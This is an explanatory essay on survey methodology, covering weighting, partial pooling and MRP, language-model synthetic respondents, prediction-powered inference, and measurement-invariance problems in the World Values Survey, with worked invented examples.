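Big Five questionnaires were developed mostly in rich Western countries, and they often measure personality poorly elsewhere. In a 2019 paper, the economist Rachid Laajaj and colleagues analyzed face-to-face surveys of almost 95,000 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries and found that commonly used questions generally did not measure the intended traits. Respondents' answering habits, the presence of an interviewer and low levels of education may all have distorted the replies. The same kind of questions measured the traits much better among volunteers who answered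 online in the same countries.

That contrast complicates weighting because the volunteers resemble the people already in a value dataset, while the scores are least trustworthy for the people missing from it. If an interviewer's presence changes how people describe themselves, scores from a website aren't on the same scale as a target from a face-to-face survey, and weighting to match that target could add bias.

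Self-reported personality scores are also subject to the reference-group problem. People tend to judge how open or hard-working they are by comparing themselves with those around them, so two countries can differ greatly in openness and still have the same average score. Weighting within a single country avoids much of this problem, provided that the benchmark survey and the value dataset ask the same questions of people with similar points of comparison. Using one country's target for another requires measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in both countries.

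### Weighting and statistical control

Researchers often say they have "controlled for" personality, which usually means they included it in a regression. Controlling for openness compares people who are equally open, whereas weighting by openness estimates what share of a population agrees with a statement.

Suppose that 20% of the graduates are low in openness, and that 56% of these agree, compared with 36% of the other graduates. The graduates' overall figure is still 40%. In the unweighted sample, non-graduates agree 30 points more often than graduates. Weighting by openness widens the gap to 35 points, because it restores low-openness non-graduates to their share of the population. A regression that controls for openness gives a gap of 29 points, which is the difference between non-graduates and graduates both among people low in openness (85% against 56%) and among everyone else (65%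 against 36%). The other 6 points of the weighted gap arise because non-graduates are less open on average.

Both figures are correct. Someone who wants to know whether schooling itself is associated with different views might prefer 29. But anyone describing what the two groups value needs 35, because less open people are still part of the town, and controlling for openness would remove a real difference in values from the comparison. The regression's coefficients also don't show how many people of each kind live in the town, so researchers would have to average its predictions over the town's true mix of people to get back to 64.5%.

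Adding a control doesn't correct a skewed sample either. Hillygus and colleagues found that the relationship between political knowledge and voting differed between the home and online samples of 2012, and a simple control for the type of interview did not account for the difference. Similarly, Buchanan's study found that openness was related to how people voted among volunteers but not among paid panel members. Weighting can't reconcile those two samples if less open volunteers think differently from less open panel members.

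### Variables closer to values

Other variables, such as civic engagement, may serve the same purpose as personality with less trouble. People who vote and volunteer are more willing to answer surveys, and they often hold different views from people who don't. In the 2012 election study, online respondents were 12 points more likely than those interviewed at home to know where to vote, and also 12 points more likely to say they had voted in a primary. These gaps largely disappeared in 2016, when the online respondents were newly recruited. Government surveys provide benchmarks for volunteering and voter registration. In the Pew Research Center's tests of opt-in samples, adjusting for political variables, including voter registration, removed more error than adjusting for demographics had.

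Past vote has an even better benchmark, since official results give every party's exact share. Pollsters in many countries weight by past vote. But some people misremember whom they voted for, or claim to have voted when they didn't. Weighting by past vote is also most useful for questions that divide the parties.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried to describe people's values directly. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of the values that would explain them. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. For comparison, they also trained it with the person's demographics, the raw ratings or no information about the person in place of the profile.

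In the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the raw ratings. Five of the six datasets recorded demographics, and profiles predicted better than demographics in four of them. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of answers to American opinion surveys, where political affiliation was highly predictive. In the other four, demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement over knowing nothing about the person. Two of these four, including PRISM, were small enough to make the comparison noisy, so the strongest evidence comes from ratings of hate speech and from DICES, the chatbot safety ratings used in the tests of annotator selection.

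Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared a profile. Two groups kept 60% of the useful information in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA, and eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. The groups were less informative on the other two large datasets. In every large dataset that recorded demographics, the shared-profile groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of a similar size.

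These groups look like promising strata because they predict answers, but the study didn't test whether they also predict who takes part. It's also unknown what share of a population fits each profile. To find out, researchers would have to ask a probability sample to rate enough answers for the model to assign each person to a group. If they only need results for a single question, they might as well ask the probability sample directly. Sorting the sample into groups makes more sense if the opt-in dataset contains thousands of other ratings that people in the small sample don't have time to provide.

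### Weighting by the value itself

The more closely a weighting variable is related to the value under study, the more bias it can remove, but the more the result depends on the benchmark. Among the town's non-graduates, the two openness groups differ by 20 points, so an error of 10 percentage points in the benchmark shifts the town's estimate by 0.7 × 0.10 × 20, or 1.4 points. With a variable that separates non-graduates by 60 points, the same error shifts the estimate by 4.2 points. If the researchers weighted by the answer itself, the shift would be the full 7 points, and the estimate would repeat the benchmark regardless of how the 400 non-graduates who volunteered answered that question.

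Researchers can do this without noticing. Dutwin and colleagues found that authoritarianism predicted participation even after demographic controls, which makes it an attractive weighting variable. But political scientists commonly measure authoritarianism by asking whether children should be obedient or self-reliant, which is almost exactly the question in the invented survey. Weighting by such a scale would take the answer from whichever survey supplied the target. That may still help with other questions, as weighting to the official vaccination count can, but the researchers shouldn't present the obedience figure as their own finding.

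A benchmark this close to the value being studied also goes out of date quickly. If support for obedience in the town fell after the benchmark survey, weights fitted to the old figure would pull the new estimate back towards it and hide the change. Adults' openness usually changes slowly, so a benchmark for it that is a few years old does less harm.

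## Estimating the views of small groups

Every variable that researchers add to their weights, such as age or openness to experience, divides the sample into smaller strata. PLURAL's strata contain about four people each, far too few to show what any one group thinks. To estimate the views of such groups, researchers can use other people's answers or ask a language model to answer as a member of the group would.

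### Partial pooling

In an invented survey, 14 of the 20 respondents from one group agree with a statement, while the mean across all groups is 50%. Researchers could report the group's own 70%, but with 20 respondents its standard error is 10 points. They could report the overall 50%, but that ignores everything the group's members said. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two figures, where

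weight on own data = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

and the overall mean gets the rest of the weight. Here n is the number of respondents in the group, and σ² is the variance of individual answers within it, which is p(1 − p) for a yes/no question. Dividing σ² by n gives the variance that chance adds to the group's average. The remaining term, τ, is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages around the overall mean, so it measures how much the groups really differ.

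If τ is 10 points, the weight is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.21/20), or 0.49. The estimate is then 0.49 × 70% + 0.51 × 50%, or about 60%. With 200 respondents and the same 70%, the weight rises to 0.90 and the estimate to 68%. A group with no respondents gets the overall mean.

The formula weights each figure by the inverse of its error variance as an estimate of the group's true view. That variance is σ²/n for the group's own average and τ² for the overall mean. The two count equally when the group has σ²/τ² respondents, which is 21 in this example. If the true averages differed by 5 points instead of 10, the group would need 84 respondents.

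Researchers usually estimate τ from the data. Suppose the raw averages of many groups of 20 have a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Chance alone would produce about 10.2, so the estimate of τ is √(14.3² − 10.2²), or about 10 points. With only a few groups, this estimate is imprecise, and so is the amount of pooling based on it.

Across many groups like these, the raw averages and the overall mean both have a typical error of about 10 points. Partial pooling reduces the error to 7.

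### The cost to unusual groups

Pooling makes the estimates for some groups less accurate. Suppose that 80% of a group would agree with a statement. With 20 respondents, the group's pooled estimate will average only 67%, and its typical error will be 14 points, compared with 9 points for the raw average. If the groups' true views follow a bell curve, pooling makes the estimate worse for groups more than about 18 points from the overall mean, which is roughly 8% of them. It makes a small group with unusual views look more like the majority than it is, even though recording such views may be the reason for collecting the data.

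Pooling also understates how much groups disagree. In the example, the standard deviation is 10 points for the true averages, 14 for the raw averages and 7 for the pooled estimates. The raw averages would therefore exaggerate the number of groups with extreme views, and the pooled estimates would understate it.

Researchers can reduce this error by pooling each group's estimate towards those of similar groups. If the group at 70% belongs to a religious minority whose other groups average 65%, pooling within that minority gives an estimate between 65% and 70%. Recruiting more members of the group is more reliable, because with 200 respondents, pooling would lower the estimate for the group at 80% by only about 2 points.

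### MRP step by step

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) applies partial pooling to every stratum at once. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little published the method in 1997.

Researchers start by fitting a multilevel model, which describes each stratum as a sum of effects. With three variables, it might be

logit(share who agree) = overall level + age effect + education effect + region effect

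The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and using it keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. The five variables in the earlier example made 1,200 strata, but the model needs only 22 effects for them, one for each category. It estimates a separate τ for each variable and pulls the effects of categories with few respondents towards zero.

Researchers then predict agreement in every stratum, including the empty ones. Suppose the overall level is 0, which corresponds to 50%, and the effects are −0.6 for graduates, 0.3 for people over 50 and 0.4 for a rural region. The prediction for older rural graduates is then 0.1, or 52.5%, even if none of them took part. This prediction assumes that the three effects add up, so it would miss an opinion peculiar to older rural graduates. To allow for such opinions, researchers can add terms for combinations, which the model also pools.

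Finally, researchers average the predictions by population counts:

estimate = sum of (people in stratum × predicted share) ÷ total population

This is post-stratification with predictions in place of raw averages. Unlike raking, it requires a count for every combination of characteristics.

Suppose the 400 non-graduates who volunteered in the invented town come from four of its five districts, and τ is 5 points. The table applies the shrinkage formula with an overall mean of 70%, which is a simplified version of what a full model would do.

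| Invented example | Respondents | Agree | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate | Share of all non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 200 | 71% | 0.70 | 70.7% | 30% |
| District B | 120 | 67.5% | 0.59 | 68.5% | 20% |
| District C | 60 | 65% | 0.42 | 67.9% | 20% |
| District D | 20 | 90% | 0.19 | 73.8% | 20% |
| District E | 0 | – | 0 | 70.0% | 10% |

Ordinary post-stratification has no survey answers to use for district E. If the researchers leave the district out, they get 73.1% for the non-graduates, and the 20 people in district D supply over a fifth of the weight. Averaging the pooled estimates gives 70.3%. The pooled figure is probably more accurate if district D's 90% was a fluke. But if 90% of its non-graduates really agree, pooling puts the district 16 points too low and the overall figure about 3 points too low.

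MRP can work on very skewed samples. Before the 2012 US presidential election, researchers polled Xbox users, 93% of whom were men, compared with 47% of the electorate. After applying MRP, they got estimates that agreed with those from large representative polls.

The method still assumes that the respondents in each stratum are typical of it. In the invented town, 80% of all non-graduates would agree, but only 70% of the non-graduate volunteers do, and pooling among the volunteers cannot correct the difference. The method also assumes that the question works equally well in every group.

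### HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied partial pooling to ratings of AI answers. Their project, HUMAINE, had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower measures such as communication style. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that demographic recruitment matters.

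The project recruited from 22 strata, each defined by country and one other characteristic. Each country has three age bands and four ethnic groups, and there are three political groups in the US and five in the UK. A Hispanic Democrat under 35 therefore belongs to three strata. Each stratum produced between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in only about 130 to 190 of them.

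For a given participant, the statistical model calculates the advantage η of language model A over language model B. This is the difference in their general popularity, plus the difference in adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are then in the proportions

e^η : ν : e^(−η)

where ν sets how common ties are. If η is 0.2 and ν is 0.23, A wins 54% of the time and B 36%, with ties making up the other 10%. Partial pooling pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the data show a consistent difference between groups.

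Petrova and colleagues calculated population scores by averaging the adjustments using what they describe as census weights. They did this separately for age, ethnicity and politics, so older Black Democrats get the sum of three adjustments, with no adjustment for that specific combination. Neither country's census records party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the most popular.

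Ranks can overstate disagreement. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in popularity could move one of them several places. But that applies to ethnicity and politics as well as age, so it doesn't easily explain why age stands out. Age may stand out because older people chose different topics, on which different models do well. The adjustments leave out education and gender, and weighting people from Prolific by age does not add the Americans who never use chatbots.

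### A test of partial pooling

HUMAINE has no true ranking against which to check its estimates. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) could check estimates by treating the full results of a Korean media-use survey of 8,675 respondents as the truth. He drew small samples from the survey and tried to recover the figures for 14 strata, one for each combination of two sexes and seven age bands. He compared ten methods at five sample sizes, with 200 samples at each size, and preregistered the design and the rules for declaring a winner.

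The table shows the average error across six yes/no questions, such as whether people use YouTube or pay for content. Direct estimation uses only the answers from the stratum itself.

| Respondents in the whole sample | Direct estimation, error in points | MRP, error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.0 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 800 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

MRP with 100 respondents was as accurate as direct estimation with about 400. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would catch up between 200 and 400 respondents, but it never did. Raking was no better than direct estimation, which is unsurprising because it changes the weights within a stratum without adding information from outside it.

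Some estimates missed by much more than these averages. With 800 respondents, MRP's worst estimate for any stratum was typically off by about 20 points, compared with 27 for direct estimation. MRP's 95% intervals also contained the true figure too rarely, 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not remove the bias from pooling. With 100 respondents, coverage was 68% in the quarter of cases where nearly everyone or almost no one gave a particular answer. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because the model used unweighted counts while the true figures were weighted.

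Copying the previous year's results gave an error of 3.7 points, which was lower than MRP's error until the new sample reached 800 respondents. The previous year's survey did well because it was large, with 9,699 respondents. Anyone with access to a large recent survey of the same population should probably use it before paying for a small new one.

The fourfold saving may not hold for values. Kim cites a 2013 study of 89 political issues, in which Buttice and Highton found that MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample. Age may predict whether a Korean uses YouTube better than it predicts whether they value obedience. Kim also drew his samples at random from the survey he was trying to match, so whether someone was sampled did not depend on their answer. He wanted figures for the strata themselves, so he did not need MRP's final averaging step.

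### Language models as respondents

Two of Kim's ten methods used synthetic respondents, which are language models answering as members of a group. Researchers give a model a persona, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and ask it the survey questions. Thousands of these answers cost little, and they can cover people recruiters have not managed to reach.

Early results looked promising. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports tetrachoric correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between the model's answers and the participants' own. This measure treats a yes/no answer as showing whether someone falls above or below a threshold on a continuous scale. A high correlation means that the right people tend to say yes, but the overall percentage of yes answers can still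 be wrong.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes work by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that model-generated answers can misrepresent the variation in a population and its subgroups. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. It reports that models given an identity can misportray the group and make its members seem more alike than they are.

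Newer models have not solved the problem. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared the results of three surveys with answers from "digital twins", each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 given an extended profile of one real respondent. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the human results by an average of 12 points, and by more than 15 points on 28% of the questions. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the twins could take the same survey weights as the people they copied. The mix of people was therefore right by design, and better weighting could not have removed the error.

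The average error was larger within each party than for the country as a whole, at 16 points for Republicans and 14 for Democrats. Errors in opposite directions would produce this pattern because they cancel out in the total. This fits the finding in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups. Partial pooling tends to understate those differences. The average error was also larger for Black adults (15 points) than for white adults (12.5 points), though smaller human samples of Black adults could account for some of that gap.

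The twins also agreed with one another far more than real adults did. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real adults. Every twin thought China's influence had been growing, while 62% of real adults did. Only 3% of the twins said "keeps his promises" describes President Trump "not at all well", compared with 40% of real adults.

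A synthetic sample can match the human percentages on every question and still contain no realistic people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this by comparing whole sets of answers. For each human respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar synthetic one, relative to the distances between human samples. All six language models left some kinds of people without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the human percentages. That method had the advantage of starting from human data, but it is still a weak baseline because it ignores how a person's answers relate to each other.

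### Values, and people missing from the source

Synthetic respondents seem to do a little better on questions about values. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel whose members have answered surveys for years. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and compared the personas' predictions with the same people's later answers. The overall distributions of answers were closest on subjects tied to stable attributes and values, including politics and religion.

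Predictions for individuals barely improved with more information. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers with no information about the respondent. Adding 34 background variables raised this to 51%, and adding the most relevant earlier answers raised it to 53%. Accuracy was lowest for people with rare patterns of answers, whom researchers studying small groups most need to predict correctly. Jia and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between men and women or between age groups. They also found little difference among the three language models they tried, so choosing another model may not help much.

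Personas built from values seem to work better than those built from demographics. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues turned real respondents' answers to some World Values Survey questions into short descriptions, then had language models use them to answer other questions from the survey. In a test on ten countries, this generally reduced the error compared with demographic personas, most of all in countries such as Ghana that appear less in the models' training data. The answers still varied much less than people's, so Abels and colleagues widened each predicted distribution while keeping its average fixed. But the method needs real people's answers to questions about their values, so any skew in that sample carries over to the personas.

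Kim's study drew its personas from a public collection that contains nobody under 19, but the survey's youngest stratum runs from 10 to 19. Nineteen-year-olds therefore stood in for the whole stratum. Their synthetic answers differed by about 7 points from those of real 19-year-olds and by 12 from those of the whole stratum. Reweighting the personas could not fix this, because weights cannot supply ages that are missing from the collection.

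Estimates can also be inaccurate for groups that the source does include. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study in Singapore by Tan and colleagues, in which synthetic answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

### Synthetic answers inside a model

Inaccurate synthetic answers can still contain useful information about how groups differ. Kim tested this by removing each stratum from the sample in turn and estimating it without any respondents. The synthetic answers came from Google's Gemini and EXAONE, a model made by the Korean company LG. EXAONE generated the answers used in the first two rows of the table.

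| Method for a stratum with no respondents | Error with 50 respondents elsewhere | Error with 800 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers as the starting estimate | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Synthetic answers, corrected for bias | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| MRP with more detailed age and sex effects | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| MRP with EXAONE's answers as a covariate | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| MRP with Gemini's answers as a covariate | 8.3 | 3.7 |

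In the first method, real answers from a stratum gradually replace the synthetic ones. A stratum with no real answers keeps its synthetic estimate no matter how many people respond in other strata, so its error never falls. The second method measures how wrong the synthetic answers are in the other strata and subtracts a similar error from the estimate for the stratum with no real answers. This helps when the synthetic answers are badly biased, but measuring the bias in a small sample adds noise.

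A covariate is an extra predictor in the regression model. Suppose a language model puts agreement at 90% among people in their twenties and 10% among those in their seventies, while the true figures are 70% and 40%. The language model exaggerates the difference but correctly predicts which group agrees more. MRP can use the strata with respondents to estimate how much to shrink such differences, then apply the same adjustment to strata without respondents. If the synthetic answers are useless, their coefficient falls to about zero and the estimates are about the same as those from ordinary MRP.

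With 50 respondents, Gemini's answers reduced the error by nearly 3 points compared with ordinary MRP, and by 1.5 points compared with the more detailed version. EXAONE's answers reduced it no more than the extra detail did. Kim presents the covariate method as exploratory because he designed it after seeing the registered results and tried it on only one survey. He also removed only one stratum at a time, so when women in their twenties were missing, the model still had data from men of that age.

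### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small sample of human answers with a large number of predictions. Researchers have the model predict answers for everyone in a large group, including the few people who actually respond. For an average, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, give a formula that amounts to

estimate = average human answer + λ × (average prediction for the large group − average prediction for those who responded)

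In a hypothetical example, 200 randomly chosen people respond and 58% agree. The model had predicted 70% agreement for these people and 74% for the 20,000 others in the large group. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 58% + (74% − 70%), or 62%. The predictions were 12 points too high for the respondents, so the method subtracts 12 points from the 74%.

The model has to distinguish people who agree from people who don't, but it doesn't have to be accurate on average, because the human answers correct its bias. If its predictions vary as much as the real answers, setting λ to 1 makes the estimate more precise only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5. With no correlation, the variance would double, and the 200 respondents would give only as much precision as 100 would without the model.

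A later version, PPI++, therefore chooses λ from the data and sets it near zero when the predictions are useless. If the large group is much bigger than the sample, the best choice multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. With a correlation of 0.8, 200 respondents would give the same precision as about 556 would without predictions. With 0.3, the equivalent is only 220, which may explain why Xu and Sun describe the gains from PPI++ in practice as often small or negligible. They propose using predictions only for the kinds of people for whom they are informative. A model might predict well for graduates and badly for everyone else, and mixing the two could cancel out the benefit.

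An experiment in Brazil gives some support to the general idea of supplementing a sample with predictions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used volunteers' choices between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. A random sample of the volunteers gave better estimates of all the volunteers' preferences when it was supplemented with predictions from a language model trained on such choices.

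Prediction-powered inference helps less with small groups. The 12-point correction in the invented example is an average over all 200 people, and the model might be 30 points too high for one minority and nearly right for the rest. Correcting the minority's estimate requires answers from its own members, and with only 20 of them, the correction is about as noisy as their raw average unless the predictions are good. The standard method also requires respondents to be a random sample of the large group. If they are volunteers who value obedience less than others like them, the method will shift the predictions towards the volunteers' views.

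## Populations whose answers are measured badly

Weighting, targeted recruitment and partial pooling all assume that the recorded answers show what respondents think. But some groups' answers don't, and other groups have never been asked. Both problems occur even in the most careful surveys of values.

### Who is missing from the World Values Survey

GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 92 countries and territories in the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Only four (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) are in sub-Saharan Africa, a region of nearly 50 countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, with over 100 million people, is absent, as are Saudi Arabia, Afghanistan and North Korea. The two programmes have reached 118 countries and territories since 1981, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. Some of these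 are not members of the United Nations, so more than 75 of its 193 members have never taken part. The World Values Survey began its part of a new round in January 2024, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started in its first country in December 2025.

In each country, the World Values Survey aims to represent adults who have lived there in private households for the past six months. This excludes prisoners, soldiers in barracks, care home residents, refugees in camps and people who arrived less than six months ago.

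National teams also leave out regions that are small, remote or dangerous. Pew Research Center (2023) lists the 2018 survey in China as covering 98% of the population, up from 85% in 2007. The missing 2% live in Tibet and Xinjiang, and Xinjiang is home to most of China's Uyghurs. In Myanmar, according to the documentation for the World Values Survey's *Wave 7*, the team left out four states with 9% of the population, partly because of fighting. The team had planned to include one of them, Rakhine, until war made that impossible. Its population figures came from the 2014 census, which left more than a million people uncounted, most of them Rohingya Muslims in Rakhine. Weights fitted to that census could not have represented them even if interviewers had reached the state.

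Speakers of minority languages can be missing from regions that a survey does cover. Each team has to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. In India, only Hindi passes that threshold, and GESIS lists it as the only language used in the survey there. Yet fewer than half of Indians named Hindi as their mother tongue in the 2011 census. Peru's survey was in Spanish only, since about 14% of Peruvians grew up speaking Quechua, just short of the threshold. The Philippine team used seven languages.

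Response rates vary with how each team worked. In Egypt, interviewers completed interviews at 1,200 of 1,671 households (72%), and 22% refused, according to the World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report*. That rate is high, but the team replaced households after three failed visits, and replaced 17 of its 150 sampling areas for security reasons. People with no education made up 26% of the population but 20% of the sample. The Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand* describes a postal survey of people on the electoral roll. The team selected several times as many names as the 1,200 replies it wanted, and expected too few young people to answer.

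Leaving out people who don't speak the survey's language can also make the response rate look higher. An undated reporting form, the World Values Survey's *Study Description*, groups people who don't speak English with the dead and the ill as "not eligible". If a team selects 1,000 people, 100 of whom don't speak the survey's language, and 540 of the others reply, the response rate is 60% of those eligible, although only 54% of the people selected took part.

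### Omitted questions and concealed views

The Egyptian team dropped 36 questions as too sensitive for security or cultural reasons. The question list in World Values Survey (2024) shows that most of them were about confidence in the army, police, courts and government, as well as corruption, belief in God, homosexuality, sex before marriage and the government's right to monitor email. The team in Myanmar also deleted sensitive questions, with the agreement of the survey's secretariat.

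False answers are harder to spot in the data than missing questions. People who fear the authorities or their neighbours may refuse to answer, say they don't know, or give the approved answer, which looks the same whether or not they believe it.

About 84% of the interviews conducted up to December 2021 for the latest World Values Survey were face to face, which gives people more reason to be careful about their answers, and others may be listening. The dataset includes a variable for the privacy of each interview, and the South Korean team allowed interviews in streets and cafés when it couldn't hold them at home, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*.

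The interviewer's identity can also change the answers. In 2016 Claire Adida and colleagues reported that people in 14 African countries gave systematically different answers to interviewers from their own ethnic group than to interviewers from other groups. If all the interviewers come from the majority, a minority's answers may be biased in one direction.

### Response styles and translation

People also differ in how they answer questionnaires, and some agree with almost any statement. Suppose half of a group think children should learn obedience before independence and half think the reverse, but 20% of people on each side say yes to everything. Then 60% will agree that obedience should come first, and 60% will agree that independence should. Researchers can detect this problem by asking about both statements, because the two figures add up to 120%. They can avoid it by making people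 choose between the statements.

Other people choose the ends of a scale, or rate everything highly. For a questionnaire on human values with answers from 1 to 6, GESIS recommends centring the answers, which means subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of each value. Suppose Ana gives tradition a 6 and averages 5.5 across all the values, while Ben gives it a 4 and averages 3. Ben's centred score is 1 and Ana's is 0.5, so tradition counts as a higher priority for Ben although his raw rating is lower. Centring assumes that a high average only reflects a habit of giving high ratings. If Ana does care more about everything, the correction removes a real difference.

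Translation can also add errors. A word for obedience might suggest respect for one's parents in one language and submission in another. The team in Myanmar tested its translation before the survey and tried the questionnaire on 16 adults. A test of this size will probably catch a phrase that confuses most people, but if 10% of the population misread a question, there is a 19% chance that none of the 16 adults will misread it.

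Even an accurate translation can change people's answers. In a study reported in 2019, the political scientists Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits randomly assigned bilingual people in Estonia to an interview in Estonian or Russian. Those interviewed in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, expressed more support for gender equality.

### Measurement invariance

Researchers can test for some of these problems if they have several questions about the same value. They assume that

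answer = intercept + loading × value + random error

where "value" is the person's position on an underlying scale, such as how much they prize independence. The loading is how strongly the question reflects that value, and the intercept is the typical answer of someone whose position is zero. Measurement invariance has three main levels, each of which adds a condition.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
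|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the value | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Suppose the answer to a question about divorce is 3 plus the person's position on the scale in one country, and 4.5 plus their position in another. The loadings match, so researchers can compare the permissiveness of young and old people within each country. But people with identical values answer 1.5 points higher in the second country, so comparing the two countries' average scores is misleading.

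To test for invariance, researchers usually fit the model to all the groups at once. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts too, and check whether the model fits much worse. The test needs a reasonable number of people in each group, and 20 respondents from a minority are too few, so researchers often can't test the groups they have most reason to worry about.

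### The dispute over the Inglehart–Welzel scales

Big Five questionnaires often fail such tests outside rich Western countries, and critics make a similar complaint about the best-known scales from the World Values Survey. Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values combines 12 questions in four components. Autonomy means choosing independence and imagination, but not obedience, as important qualities in children. Choice means accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The other two components are support for gender equality and for giving people a say in decisions.

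In 2016 José Alemán and Dwight Woods tested this index and related scales, including the two dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used for their survey on chatbot answers. They concluded that the World Values Survey's value scales are mostly not comparable "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". Their test covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and three of the four were represented by one country each.

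*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) extended the test to 99 countries and all ten zones. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was very weak, statistically insignificant or negative. The full index therefore failed even the configural test. Only the choice component was comparable across countries, and only under a newer method that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts. Researchers can't calculate that component in full for Egypt in 2018, because the team there dropped the question on homosexuality.

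Welzel and Ronald Inglehart replied in 2016 that their scales describe societies rather than individuals. They argued that random errors in people's answers cancel out in a national average, and that the averages are strongly related to outcomes such as democracy. Random errors do cancel out, but a mistranslation or a widespread habit of agreeing shifts answers in the same direction, so the error remains in the average.

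In a further defence, *Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) argues that the failed tests may be weak evidence of how people understand the questions. When countries' averages are far apart, a scale with fixed ends can make these tests fail through arithmetic alone. Suppose half of the people in a country accept divorce and half accept abortion. The correlation between the two answers can be as high as 1. If half still accept divorce but only 5% accept abortion, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23, even if everyone understands both questions. The loadings would then look weak although nothing was wrong with the translation.

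This objection is good, but it doesn't invalidate Sokolov's result. He treated nine of the 12 questions as ordered categories and estimated correlations on an underlying continuous scale, which reduces the problem.

Welzel and Inglehart also argue that the index is "formative", meaning that its items define it, much as a basket of goods defines a price index. The items then don't have to correlate with one another. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of the key arguments are wrong and that this one lacks sufficient theoretical support. Even if the items define the index, each item must still mean the same thing everywhere, just as a price index would be misleading if a "loaf" were twice as large in one country as in another.

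Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accept that researchers can apply invariance tests too narrowly, but they reject giving expected correlations priority over these tests. Suppose people with little schooling are more likely to agree with any statement, and schooling is scarcer in less democratic countries. A scale distorted by this habit would correlate with democracy partly because of the distortion. Welzel and colleagues answered both replies in *Against the Mainstream*, which repeats the arithmetical argument with a mathematical proof.

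When a test fails, researchers need other evidence before they report that one population values autonomy more than another by a certain number of points. But the failure doesn't prove that the two populations have the same values, or even that their measured difference is badly wrong.

### When weighting makes the error larger

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population but only 2% of a sample. A proposal is actually supported by 60% of the minority and 50% of everyone else, so overall support is 51%. The survey measures everyone else correctly but puts the minority's support at 75%, 15 points too high. An error of this size would arise if three in eight members of the minority said yes to every question.

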